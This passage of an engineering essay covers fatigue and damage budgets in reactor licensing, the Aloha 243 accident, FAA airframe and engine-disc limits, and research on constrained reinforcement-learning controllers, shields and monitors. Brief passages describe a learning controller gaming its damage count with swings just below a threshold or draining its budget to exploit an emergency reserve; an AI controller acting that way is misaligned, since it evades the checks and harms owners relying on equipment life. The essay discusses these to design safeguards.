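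US reactor licences originally last up to 40 years, and the owner can apply for another 20 at a time. For each calculation that assumed a fixed lifetime, the owner can show that it still covers the longer period, extend it to the new end date, or manage the ageing during operation. *X.M1 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, NRC guidance reproduced online by the power industry's research institute, EPRI, lists fatigue monitoring as an acceptable way to manage the ageing.

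For operation from 60 to 80 years, NRC's *Generic Aging Lessons Learned for Subsequent License Renewal (GALL-SLR) Report* (2025) allows an applicant to rely on one of its standard monitoring programmes only if the plant's conditions and operating experience fall within those for which the NRC evaluated the programme. Otherwise, the applicant must address the additional ageing and strengthen the programme.

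### When the count nears its limit

An earlier version of the guidance, in EPRI's *X.M1 (NUREG-1801 R2)*, requires a new calculation if a count approaches its allowed number, or if engineers change the definition of a transient, discover an unexpected thermal event or modify a component. The plant can also calculate the actual fatigue from more detailed measurements of local pressure and temperature.

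Recalculating can be reasonable because the count for each transient measures damage only indirectly. If the example plant had 420 emergency shutdowns instead of 400, the extra 20 would add 0.005 to the corrected usage factor, while ten extra cold-water injections would add 0.10. If the recalculated factor is still too high, the operator can inspect the component more closely, repair it or replace it.

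There is a risk that engineers will keep refining the calculation until it gives an acceptable answer. In the mid-1990s, an NRC staff paper reported controversy over how to respond to a usage factor above one. The agency had meanwhile commissioned a study of components from seven plants to find out how much the water tests changed the results.

The NRC then estimated the effects of fatigue over 60 years. A later NRC review plan reports that for some components the probability of cracking approaches one between 40 and 60 years of operation. But *Issue 190* explains that the risk of core damage was low and that an increase in pipe leaks was more likely. The NRC closed the issue without new requirements, but applicants for license renewal have to account for the water's effect on fatigue.

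### Short flights at Aloha Airlines

An airliner's cabin is a pressure vessel too. Air pressure stretches the fuselage as the aircraft climbs, and the fuselage relaxes as the aircraft descends, so each flight adds one large pressure cycle, however long it lasts.

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243 was travelling between two Hawaiian islands when about 5.5 metres of its upper fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet. The crew landed the Boeing 737 on Maui. One flight attendant died, and eight of the other 94 people on board were seriously injured. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 737-200*, gives the aircraft's total use as 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of about 24 minutes per flight.

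Boeing had based its maintenance plan on about 1.5 flights per hour of flying, but Aloha's fleet made about three, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident (NTSB, 1989). Boeing recommended a full structural inspection every 20,000 hours, or 30,000 flights at its assumed rate. Aloha had adopted a shorter limit of 15,000 hours, but at its rate that allowed 45,000 flights. To inspect after 30,000 flights, Aloha would have needed a limit of 10,000 hours.

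Some of Aloha's short flights stayed too low to need full cabin pressure, so they stretched the fuselage less. The NTSB found that even after an adjustment for this, Aloha's aircraft accumulated cycles faster than any other 737s in the world.

### Glue, corrosion and missed cracks

Besides the number of flights, the joints between skin panels contributed to the problem. On early 737s, neighbouring panels overlapped by about 8 cm, and glue and three rows of rivets held them together. The glue was supposed to carry the load, but it was difficult to apply well, and some areas never bonded. Moisture entered the gaps and corroded the metal, which separated more of the joint. The rivets then had to carry the load, and cracks could start at the sharp edges of their holes.

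Counting only flights would have missed this path dependence, because the same flight did more damage once the glue had failed, and corrosion progressed even when the aircraft was parked. The NTSB considered Aloha's eight-year inspection cycle too long to catch this damage. The NTSB (1989) also told the FAA in its recommendations that Aloha often postponed corrosion repairs without recording why, and that pilots and mechanics had come to accept visible corrosion as normal.

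Boeing expected any large tear to stop at reinforcing straps, so that a flap of skin would open and let the pressure out safely. Because such damage would be obvious, a programme for ageing 737s did not include separate inspections of this part of the fuselage. But many small cracks along a row of rivets can join up suddenly, and failed glue also weakens the straps. A passenger boarding flight 243 saw a crack near the door but did not mention it to the crew.

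Aloha had inspected another joint on the same aircraft the previous November. After the accident, investigators measured five of the largest cracks there and counted the microscopic ridges that show how a crack has grown. The cracks had grown by less than 0.5 mm in the 2,624 flights since the inspection, so they must have been about 2.3 to 3.3 mm long at the time. Mechanics were supposed to use an electrical test that could reliably find cracks longer than 2 mm. There was no record of the test, and either nobody had done it or it had missed the cracks.

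The NTSB describes why such inspections are unreliable. The November inspection required inspectors to look closely at about 1,300 rivets, often at night and from scaffolding, and a person who has found no defects on hundreds of rivets starts to expect none on the next. Aloha also divided its full inspection into 52 jobs to keep its aircraft available for the next day's flights, so inspectors never assessed a whole aircraft at once.

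NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the maintenance programme's failure to detect the damage. It also faults the FAA for requiring inspection of only one pair of joints, although Boeing had advised airlines in 1987 to inspect all joints of that type. The joint that failed was not one of the pair.

### A limit for the whole aircraft

In its coverage of the accident's legacy, the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, counts about 100 mandatory FAA orders on this kind of cracking. Each order dealt with a problem that somebody had already found. In 2010, the FAA adopted a broader rule intended to address such problems earlier.

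The FAA rule concerns widespread fatigue damage, which means cracks in so many places that the structure is no longer strong enough. The agency's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) argues that inspection alone cannot prevent it, because the cracks begin too small to detect reliably and may join up before the next inspection. Manufacturers therefore have to set a limit of validity, which is the number of flights, hours or both for which they have demonstrated that widespread fatigue damage will not occur (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). An airline may not fly an aircraft past that limit.

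Limits on flights and on flight hours protect against different kinds of use. *14 CFR Part 129*, part of the airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists default limits for manufacturers that miss their deadline. For the Airbus A300-600, they are 30,000 flights and 67,500 hours. An aircraft whose flights average less than two and a quarter hours reaches the flight limit first. On 24-minute flights like Aloha's, it would reach 30,000 flights after 12,000 hours, whereas a limit on hours alone would have allowed almost 170,000 flights.

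FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) explains how manufacturers arrive at the number:

1. They choose a candidate limit from the fleet's age and existing tests.
2. They identify structures where many similar details carry similar stress, such as long rows of rivets.
3. For structures without enough evidence, they estimate when half the fleet would have widespread damage, and schedule inspections or replacements well before then.
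4. They raise or lower the candidate limit according to the maintenance it would require.

The work in the third step has to start early because some aircraft develop widespread damage much sooner than average. If the average aircraft reached it at 60,000 flights, with a standard deviation of 20%, about one in 1,000 would reach it by 23,000.

The fourth step makes the limit partly an economic choice. A manufacturer can set a low limit with little maintenance or a high one that depends on many replacements, and the FAA accepts either if the evidence supports it. The limit still depends on the loads the manufacturer assumes the airplane will meet in service, which the supporting data must state. The FAA also dropped a proposal to make manufacturers evaluate most repairs and alterations, although a poor repair can crack sooner than the original structure.

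Anyone can apply to extend a limit, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an extension counts as a major design change. The FAA advises allowing several years, for example four, because the applicant will probably have to test a full-size structure. Airlines can start flying a new type of aircraft before such a test is complete, but each aircraft may make only half as many flights as the test has simulated. If the test has reached 40,000 cycles, the limit is 20,000 flights.

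The FAA expected its rule to retire only one aircraft early in 20 years, at a present cost of $3.6 million. It valued the benefits at $4.8 million, mainly because planned maintenance would replace emergency inspections and repairs. On that estimate, the rule works more by making manufacturers find weak points and schedule maintenance in advance than by retiring aircraft early.

### Engine parts with their own counts

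A jet engine's heavy rotating discs need a stricter limit, because the engine casing may not contain the pieces if one bursts. US certification rules require the manufacturer to set a maximum number of flights for each disc. When a disc reaches its limit, mechanics remove it even if it looks sound.

Airlines count flights for each disc rather than each engine, because they move discs between engines. Manufacturers can also set different limits for different levels of thrust. Suppose a disc is allowed 20,000 flights at a lower thrust rating or 15,000 at a higher one. After 10,000 flights at the lower rating, it has used half its life and can make another 7,500 at the higher rating. The calculation is the same as for reactors, except that it uses thrust ratings instead of types of transient.

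A limit on the number of flights cannot protect against a part that was defective from the start. In July 1989, a fan disc burst on United Airlines flight 232 after about 15,500 flights, below its limit of 18,000. More than 100 people died in the crash landing. A flaw in the titanium had started a crack, which inspectors had missed in an earlier inspection. In recommendations the following year, the NTSB warned that inspectors who look for such cracks generally work alone, with little supervision and few safeguards against mistakes.

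### How a finding on one machine reaches the rest

| | Reactor components | Airframes | Life-limited engine parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators count | Transients of each listed kind | Flights, hours or both | Flights, sometimes by thrust rating |
| Who keeps the count | Plant operator | Airline | Airline, for each part |
| At the limit | Recalculate, inspect, repair or replace | Stop flying unless the FAA has approved an extension | Remove the part |
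| Main route to other units | NRC guidance and licence renewal | Mandatory FAA orders | Mandatory FAA orders |

Inspections correct the calculation in all of these systems, but only if the results reach someone who can compare them. When a manufacturer reports a structural defect, the FAA asks for the crack's length and location, the aircraft's flights and hours, and any similar findings on other aircraft. A crack found on one aircraft can then lead to an order covering every aircraft with the same joint.

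This chain failed at several points before the Aloha accident. Aloha had found a 19 cm crack on another of its 737s, along the same joint that later failed on flight 243. Boeing evaluated the airline's maintenance and noted the poor condition of its most-used 737s, but preferred to discuss the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's local inspector could not see them. After the accident, inspectors found corroded joints on almost every 737 in the fleet, and Aloha scrapped two more aircraft because they were not worth repairing.

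Reactor rules change more slowly than airliner rules. The study of seven plants and the water tests eventually affected every application for licence renewal, but the NRC does not plan to impose its 2025 guidance on plants still running under their first licence. A slower response is easier to defend for reactors because fatigue is more likely to cause leaks than a sudden disaster, and because plants differ from one another more than aircraft of the same model do.

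### A controller that changes its own duty

Several of these rules would still work if a controller could change how it ran a machine. Counting in two units, as the A300-600 limits do, would catch a controller that switched from long, steady runs to short, frequent ones. The thrust rule for engine discs handles known operating modes if engineers have tested each one. The reactor guidance treats an unexpected thermal event as a reason to recalculate, and an owner could do the same after a software update or a newly learned pattern of use.

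The reactor count would transfer less well, because it depends on a list of expected events and ignores small ones. Suppose a counter leaves out swings that the metal could survive a million times. At ten a day, they would use up about 15% of its life in 40 years, which may be tolerable. A controller that made one such swing every minute would use up all of it in less than two years, while the count stayed at zero. If its training penalised counted events, that training could also favour swings just below the threshold. Continuous stress monitoring would avoid this problem but would need more sensors and computing.

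Both systems also rely on predictable use. An aircraft with 6,000 flights left that makes 3,000 a year gives its owner two years to plan. A pump with 6,000 starts left would last more than eight years at two starts a day, but only 250 days if a controller started it 24 times a day. An annual review might come only after the pump had passed its limit.

A new aircraft may make only half as many flights as have been simulated on the test structure. This rule works because every flight includes a similar climb and descent. It would offer little protection if a controller used a cycle that the test had not included.

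Older aircraft also usually crack first, which provides a warning for the rest of the fleet. That warning is less useful if a software update changes how every machine runs on the same day. The oldest units may still fail first, but by then the others will have had just as much of the new use.

Finally, the FAA can require an aircraft to stop flying when it reaches its limit because an aircraft is safe on the ground. A transformer may be the only one supplying a neighbourhood, so its owner has to act well before it reaches its limit.

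## Proposals for giving a learning controller a damage budget

The rules for reactors and airliners rely on people to respond when a count gets high. A learning controller could instead account for the limit in every decision, either through its training or through separate software that checks its commands. The evidence for such designs comes from mathematical proofs, simulations and a few robot tests. None of the tests held a real machine to a damage budget over its service life.

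### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Many of the designs start from a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a controller observes a state and chooses an action, and these two determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds a cost to every step and limits the expected total:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ × r_t], subject to E[Σ γᵗ × c_t] ≤ B.

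Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, as before. If c_t is the damage done at step t, B serves as a damage budget.

A common training method puts a price λ on cost and adjusts it as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (c̄ − B)),

where c̄ is the average total cost in recent runs and η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the controller overspends and falls while it underspends. A fixed wear penalty has no such link to a limit. Once training ends, though, the controller keeps the behaviour it has learned, and it could still overspend if electricity prices swing more widely than they did in the training data.

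### Distant damage with almost no weight

With hourly steps and a γ of 0.99, damage 1,000 hours ahead (about six weeks) has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1/23,000. The weights of all future hours add up to only 100.

Suppose a component should last 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, and the designer sets B to 1, meaning the component's whole life. A controller could use up 1% of that life every hour and still satisfy the constraint, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, but the component would last only 100 hours. Reducing B to 100/175,000, or about 0.0006, gives the right limit for a steady damage rate. But a controller that did no damage for the first 1,000 hours could then use up 13% of the component's life per hour and still satisfy the constraint.

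Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) likewise note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily limit the long-run average. A designer can avoid the problem by adding up undiscounted damage over a fixed period.

### Averages that hide worn-out machines

A limit on the expected total can still fail to protect individual machines. If one unit in ten accumulates damage of 5 and the rest none, the average is 0.5, half of a budget of 1. At a steady damage rate, that unit would wear out in a fifth of the planned time.

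*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern with a simulated double pendulum. Two standard methods met the limit on average, but with low costs from some starting positions and high costs from others. The physics was deterministic, so random disturbances did not cause the spread.

A designer can limit the probability of an overrun instead:

P(D ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the total damage and δ is the share of machines that may exceed the budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a limit on expected cost can imply a limit of this kind, but the two are not equivalent. The expected-cost limit may have to be very strict. If nothing else is known about how damage varies, guaranteeing that at most 1% of machines reach damage of 1 requires an average of no more than 0.01.

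Mestres and colleagues propose a training method designed to respect the limit both during and after learning. With high probability, any violation stays below a bound that depends on the bias of the method's estimates and shrinks as the number of trial runs grows. By their formula, keeping the sampling error within one percentage point, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake per update, takes at least 166,000 runs per update. With a lifetime limit, each run would be a whole service life, so training would have to happen in a simulator. They also ran trained controllers on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although the practical version of the method did not meet all the assumptions of the proof. Those tests concerned movement and collision avoidance.

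Even a limit on the probability of going over budget doesn't restrict how far over the remaining machines go. Limiting conditional value at risk, the average damage among the worst cases, would help. In the ten-unit example, the worst tenth has an average damage of 5, so a limit of 1 would rule out that outcome. Sootla and colleagues tried this measure with the worst 1% of runs, but many runs still exceeded the limit in some tasks.

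### Showing the controller its remaining budget

Sauté RL aims to keep every run within budget. It adds the remaining budget z to the state:

z_next = (z − c) / γ, starting from z = B.

A γ below 1 would bring back the discounting problem. At 0.99, an unspent budget would grow by about 1% a step and nearly triple in 100 steps. Sootla and colleagues set this γ to 1 in their experiments, so z is the budget that remains.

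If z falls below zero, the controller's objective becomes infinitely bad. Any strategy with a finite expected objective therefore stays within budget with probability one. The proof assumes that such a strategy exists and that the costs, actions and transitions meet some technical conditions. A program cannot train on an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one, which makes the guarantee approximate.

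Sootla and colleagues trained each controller five times and usually tested each trained version in 100 runs. With a single pendulum, all the Sauté runs stayed within budget, while the standard methods exceeded it in some runs. Even 500 runs without an overrun would be consistent with an overrun rate of up to about 0.6%. In a harder navigation task, a few Sauté runs exceeded the budget. In the double pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns, but penalties of 10,000 or more led to new ones, which they attribute to numerical problems.

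Hiding the remaining budget from the double pendulum controller while keeping the penalty made the controller too cautious. It left much of the budget unused and did its task worse. A controller trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 handled budgets of 40 and 80 well, so an owner might be able to use the same controller on new and worn machines by entering a different starting budget.

The program must calculate the damage from each step using only the state. A battery controller's state would therefore need to include the turning points in the battery's charge history as well as the remaining budget, z. A machine with separate budgets for several parts would need a z for each part, but Sootla and colleagues did not test multiple limits. Their method also does not prevent the controller from exceeding the budget during training.

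Yu and colleagues propose a gentler penalty. Their extra variable tracks how far the total cost so far exceeds what the permitted average allows, and the penalty for further excess rises with it up to a fixed maximum. They prove that, with high probability, the total excess after T steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. If the constant in that bound were 1, the total excess over 175,000 hours would be at most equivalent to about 420 hours at the highest possible rate of excess. The real constant depends on the problem and could be much larger. The proof requires a finite number of states, known costs and some strategy that satisfies the limit by a known margin.

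An extra variable can also help to combine a lifetime limit with an instantaneous one. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, a method for controlling robot hands, record the highest cost so far:

M_next = max(M, c).

The increases in M add up to the highest cost of the run, so a training method designed for totals can handle both limits. But Zhou and colleagues apply both limits to expected values, so a single run can still exceed either one.

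### A limit on each action

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the trained controller unchanged and checks each action before it happens. If R_t is the remaining budget and T the number of steps in the budget period, the threshold is approximately

τ_t = R_t / (T − t).

The software allows an action that would cause no more damage than the threshold τ_t, and otherwise substitutes a safer fallback. It lowers the threshold when conditions look risky.

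Each action's damage is capped at a threshold, an equal share of the remaining budget, so the budget can never fall below zero. This holds only if the damage estimates are accurate and a fallback meets the threshold at every step. Tomashevskiy's proof of the budget limit assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than about B, the total budget, but they add up to 2.9 times B if a controller uses none of the budget for ten steps.

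The tests used simulated driving and treated closeness to other vehicles or the road edge as the cost. Across four tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The only comparison was with the same controller without the checks, so the results do not show whether the changing threshold works better than a fixed one. The published measures also leave out total cost, so they do not show whether the runs stayed within budget. In one task, the digits of some collision rates reappear as distances (0.1231 and 12.31, 0.1992 and 19.92), which suggests an error in the tables.

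An equal share per step would work poorly for many machines. Suppose a transformer with ordinary paper has a budget of 24 hours of normal ageing per day, starting at midnight. The first threshold is a relative ageing rate of 1, which the IEC formula gives at 98 °C. If the hot spot stays at 80 °C, unused ageing raises the threshold, but not enough to allow an hour at 110 °C until 7 p.m. The software would block a four-hour peak that began at 5 p.m., although the whole day would use only 18.5 hours of normal life. With an annual budget starting in January, the threshold would not allow an hour at 110 °C until October.

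A planner could instead give each step a weight w_t in proportion to its expected need:

τ_t = R_t × w_t / (w_t + w_(t+1) + … + w_(T−1)).

The remaining budget still cannot fall below zero. With weights of 4 for the hot hours and 0.125 for the others, the threshold for the first hot hour would be about 5.3, which is high enough to allow 110 °C. An unexpected peak at another time could still fail the test. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses predictions of future conditions to adjust the thresholds, but it can only lower them, so it cannot set aside a larger share of the budget for a valuable hour.

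### Shields and the wear they permit

A shield is software that replaces a controller's unacceptable actions. In *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) simulate shields for a village with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. A learning controller requests generator starts and stops and sets the battery's power every minute. Separate shields enforce the rules for each device and for the whole system.

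One of these rules requires each generator's average power over its last 48 hours of operation to stay below 70% of its 400 kW capacity, or 280 kW. A generator that runs at 400 kW for 24 hours must average less than 160 kW for the next 24. But power from before the 48-hour window doesn't count, so a generator could run just below 70% of capacity until it wore out.

The shields also keep the battery between 10% and 90% charge, with a reserve down to 5% for emergencies. They do not limit its total wear, which appears only as a penalty in the reward. One comparison controller discharged the battery as hard as it could and tried to keep the generators off. It wore the battery heavily, even though the same shields checked every command.

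Nekoei and colleagues' learning controller used 24% less fuel than a control rule now in industrial use, with similar battery wear, and violated no constraints in 100 simulated days. They used more of the battery's charge history than the three turning points in Kwon and Zhu's method, because three are too few to reproduce a full rainflow count. They measured wear in arbitrary units, so their wear results cannot be converted into years of battery life.

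The top-level shield simulates the next nine minutes before it accepts a command, to avoid a power shortage. The simulation has demand rising and wind falling at the fastest rates on record. Nekoei and colleagues' guarantee depends on an accurate simulator and correctly designed shields.

A shield against wear would have to look years ahead. It would need to preserve enough of the budget for the gentlest operation that still does the machine's essential job:

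R_t ≥ d_min × (L − t).

Here d_min is the damage rate in that gentlest mode, and L − t is the time until planned retirement. If the gentlest mode uses 2% of a machine's life a year and ten years remain, the shield should switch to that mode before the remaining budget falls below 20%.

### Steering towards a planned end of life

Another approach predicts how long the machine will last and adjusts its use to reach a chosen date. Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, calculate the target remaining life as the planned end of life minus the time already passed. At each step, they predict the actual remaining life by simulating wear forward until failure, with the present control setting held constant. In simplified form, the reward is

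−½ × [running costs + P × (target life − predicted life)²],

where P sets the importance of reaching the target.

They tested this on a simulated electric motor whose shaft failed after 3.4 seconds at full voltage. After about 1,500 practice runs, the controller had learned to make the shaft last about nine seconds, which was the target. Because wear in the simulation was proportional to speed, the shaft could make the same number of turns before failing in either case. The controller only spread those turns over more time, at about 38% of the original average speed. Where wear rises more steeply with use, as in transformer paper, reducing the hardest use could also increase the total work done before failure.

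The squared term penalises lasting too long as well as failing too soon, which makes the end of life a target rather than a limit. A designer who wants a limit could penalise only a predicted shortfall. The prediction would still be misleading during short peaks. If a transformer goes from 98 °C to 110 °C for an hour, a prediction that assumes it will stay at 110 °C cuts the estimate of its remaining life to a quarter.

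### Accumulated time in temporal logic

Temporal logic lets engineers write requirements about the order and timing of events in a form that software can check. An instantaneous limit on the hot-spot temperature θ becomes

always (θ ≤ 120 °C).

A rule can also require recovery within a set time:

always (if θ > 110 °C, then θ < 98 °C within 2 hours).

This still allows repeated peaks. A transformer could spend almost two hours above 110 °C, dip below 98 °C for a few minutes and heat up again. A limit on accumulated time prevents that:

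always (time above 110 °C in the past 24 hours ≤ 4 hours).

Duration calculus, a logic from the early 1990s, can express such conditions. In its standard example, a gas burner may leak for at most one-twentieth of any period of a minute or longer.

Weighting the time in each temperature band by its damage rate gives an approximate damage budget:

d₁ × T₁ + d₂ × T₂ + d₃ × T₃ ≤ B.

Suppose a transformer with ordinary paper spends 8,000 hours of a year at up to 80 °C, 600 hours between 80 °C and 98 °C, and 160 hours between 98 °C and 110 °C. At the highest IEC rate in each band, the transformer ages by at most 1,000 + 600 + 640 = 2,240 hours that year, well below a budget of 8,760. The order of the hours does not affect the total, so path-dependent wear would need other counters, such as counts of cycles of each size.

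It is easy to check a recorded history against these formulas, but much harder to prove that a controller will always satisfy them, because the timers pause and resume. In continuous time, no algorithm can answer every such question. With fixed time steps, a finite model of the machine and a maximum value for each counter, the problem is solvable in principle, but each counter multiplies the number of states to check.

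### Limits for a whole fleet

A fleet-level limit can start with the total life that all the units use over a period Y. If D_i(t) is the damage to unit i so far, the limit is

Σ [D_i(t + Y) − D_i(t)] ≤ B_fleet, summed over all units i.

A utility that can afford to replace 250 of its 10,000 transformers a year might set the annual B_fleet at 250 lives, an average of 2.5% of a life per transformer. It can divide this total among the transformers in advance, so their controllers do not need to communicate.

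A limit on simultaneous damage does require coordination:

number of units with damage rate above r ≤ K, at every moment.

If each of the 10,000 transformers must run hot for four hours a day, K, the cap on how many can run hot at once, must be at least 1,667. Staggering the hot hours reduces the number of transformers under stress during a heatwave or a fault. But a transformer that runs hot at 9 p.m. every day may age as fast as one that runs hot at 6 p.m., so both could still reach end of life in the same year.

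The utility therefore also needs a limit on failures that bunch together:

P(F > C) ≤ δ.

F is the number of failures before new equipment can arrive, and C is the number of units the utility can replace by then. If each of N units has a chance p of failing and every pair has a correlation ρ, the variance of F is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

For 10,000 transformers with a 1% chance of failure each, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 10 if failures are independent. A correlation of 0.0025 between the failures of any two transformers, as in the earlier example of a utility with good and bad years, raises it to 51. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two transformers.

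Giving transformers different damage budgets can spread out their replacements. If a utility installs 3,000 transformers in one year and lets each use 5% of its life annually, they will all reach the end of their nominal lives around year 20. Budgets ranging from 4% to 6.7%, chosen to space the replacement dates evenly, would spread the work over years 15 to 25, at about 300 transformers a year.

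### Counting damage independently of the controller

All of these limits need a running estimate of damage. A separate program should calculate it, preferably from its own sensors, and the learning controller should be unable to change it. Otherwise, an error in the controller's damage estimate would affect both its decisions and the check on them.

The monitor should also include a margin for error:

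D_estimated + k × σ ≤ B,

where σ is the uncertainty of the total and k sets the degree of caution. Independent errors partly cancel over time, but a constant bias does not. If a transformer's temperature sensor always reads 3 °C too low, the true damage by the IEC formula reaches 1 when the counter shows only 0.71.

Inspections can correct the monitor's estimate of accumulated damage. Suppose the monitor estimates damage of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and an inspection gives 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives 0.58, with a standard error of about 0.045. The operator should also look for the cause of the difference. If the monitor has underestimated the damage rate throughout, its future estimates should also be raised by 16%.

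An alarm based only on total damage comes late. A component that is budgeted to use 5% of its life a year but actually uses 20% will reach 80% after four years, with one year left. An alarm for any month above one and a half times the planned rate would go off after the first month, when the component had used less than 2% of its life. A daily alarm with a higher threshold could catch sudden changes sooner. Seasonal equipment needs a separate planned rate for each month.

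A rate alarm cannot replace the limit on total damage. A controller that always ran at 1.49 times the planned rate would never trigger the monthly alarm, but it would use up a 20-year life in 13.4 years.

### When the budget runs out but the machine must keep running

Sometimes stopping equipment does more harm than wearing it further, as when a village has only one working generator in winter or a hospital depends on a single transformer. The proofs for per-action limits don't cover this case because they assume that an acceptable action always exists.

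The proposals differ in how they treat actions after the budget is gone. In Sauté RL, every action then receives the same penalty. The remaining budget cannot recover when γ is 1, so the controller gains nothing from gentle use or even from doing its job. Yu and colleagues use a penalty that keeps rising with further damage, so a controller trained with it would still be penalized less for limiting the overrun. Tomashevskiy's software would reject every action that causes damage and use the fallback each time, which would work only if the fallback kept the essential supply running.

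An owner can hold back part of the damage budget for emergencies. The microgrid in Nekoei and colleagues' study has short-term reserves of this kind, since its generators can briefly exceed 400 kW by up to 40 kW. A lifetime reserve would need a rule for who may use it, and emergency damage should still count towards the total. If using the reserve carried no penalty, the controller could learn to use up the ordinary budget early and then rely on the reserve.

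The owner also has to order a replacement in time. If delivery takes two years and heavy use could consume 10% of a machine's life a year, the owner should order while at least 20% is left. After that, a well-designed controller would prioritize the essential supply and provide it in the least damaging way. A machine rarely fails as soon as its budget runs out, so the operator can compare the added risk of a breakdown with the certain harm of stopping. If a breakdown could kill people, as at Sayano-Shushenskaya, stopping may still be the better choice.

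### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove much broader claims about the physical effects of AI systems. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, in which a world model predicts the effects of a system's actions, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification within the model. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded the Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this kind of proof.

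A damage budget would fit this approach. The specification could require, for example, that a transformer's damage stay below 1 for 20 years with at least 99% probability. The world model would then need a damage law as well as models of weather and demand. A verifier could divide the proof into months by showing that each month ends with enough budget for the next. To keep the total chance of failure within 1% over 240 months, it could allow a chance of about 0.004% each month.

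The proof would hold only within the world model, so the verifier could miss damage that the model leaves out, such as lithium plating in a battery. Both efforts are still at the research stage in 2026, and they aim mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI rather than slow wear. Engineers would still have to supply the damage law, the budget and the inspections used to correct them.
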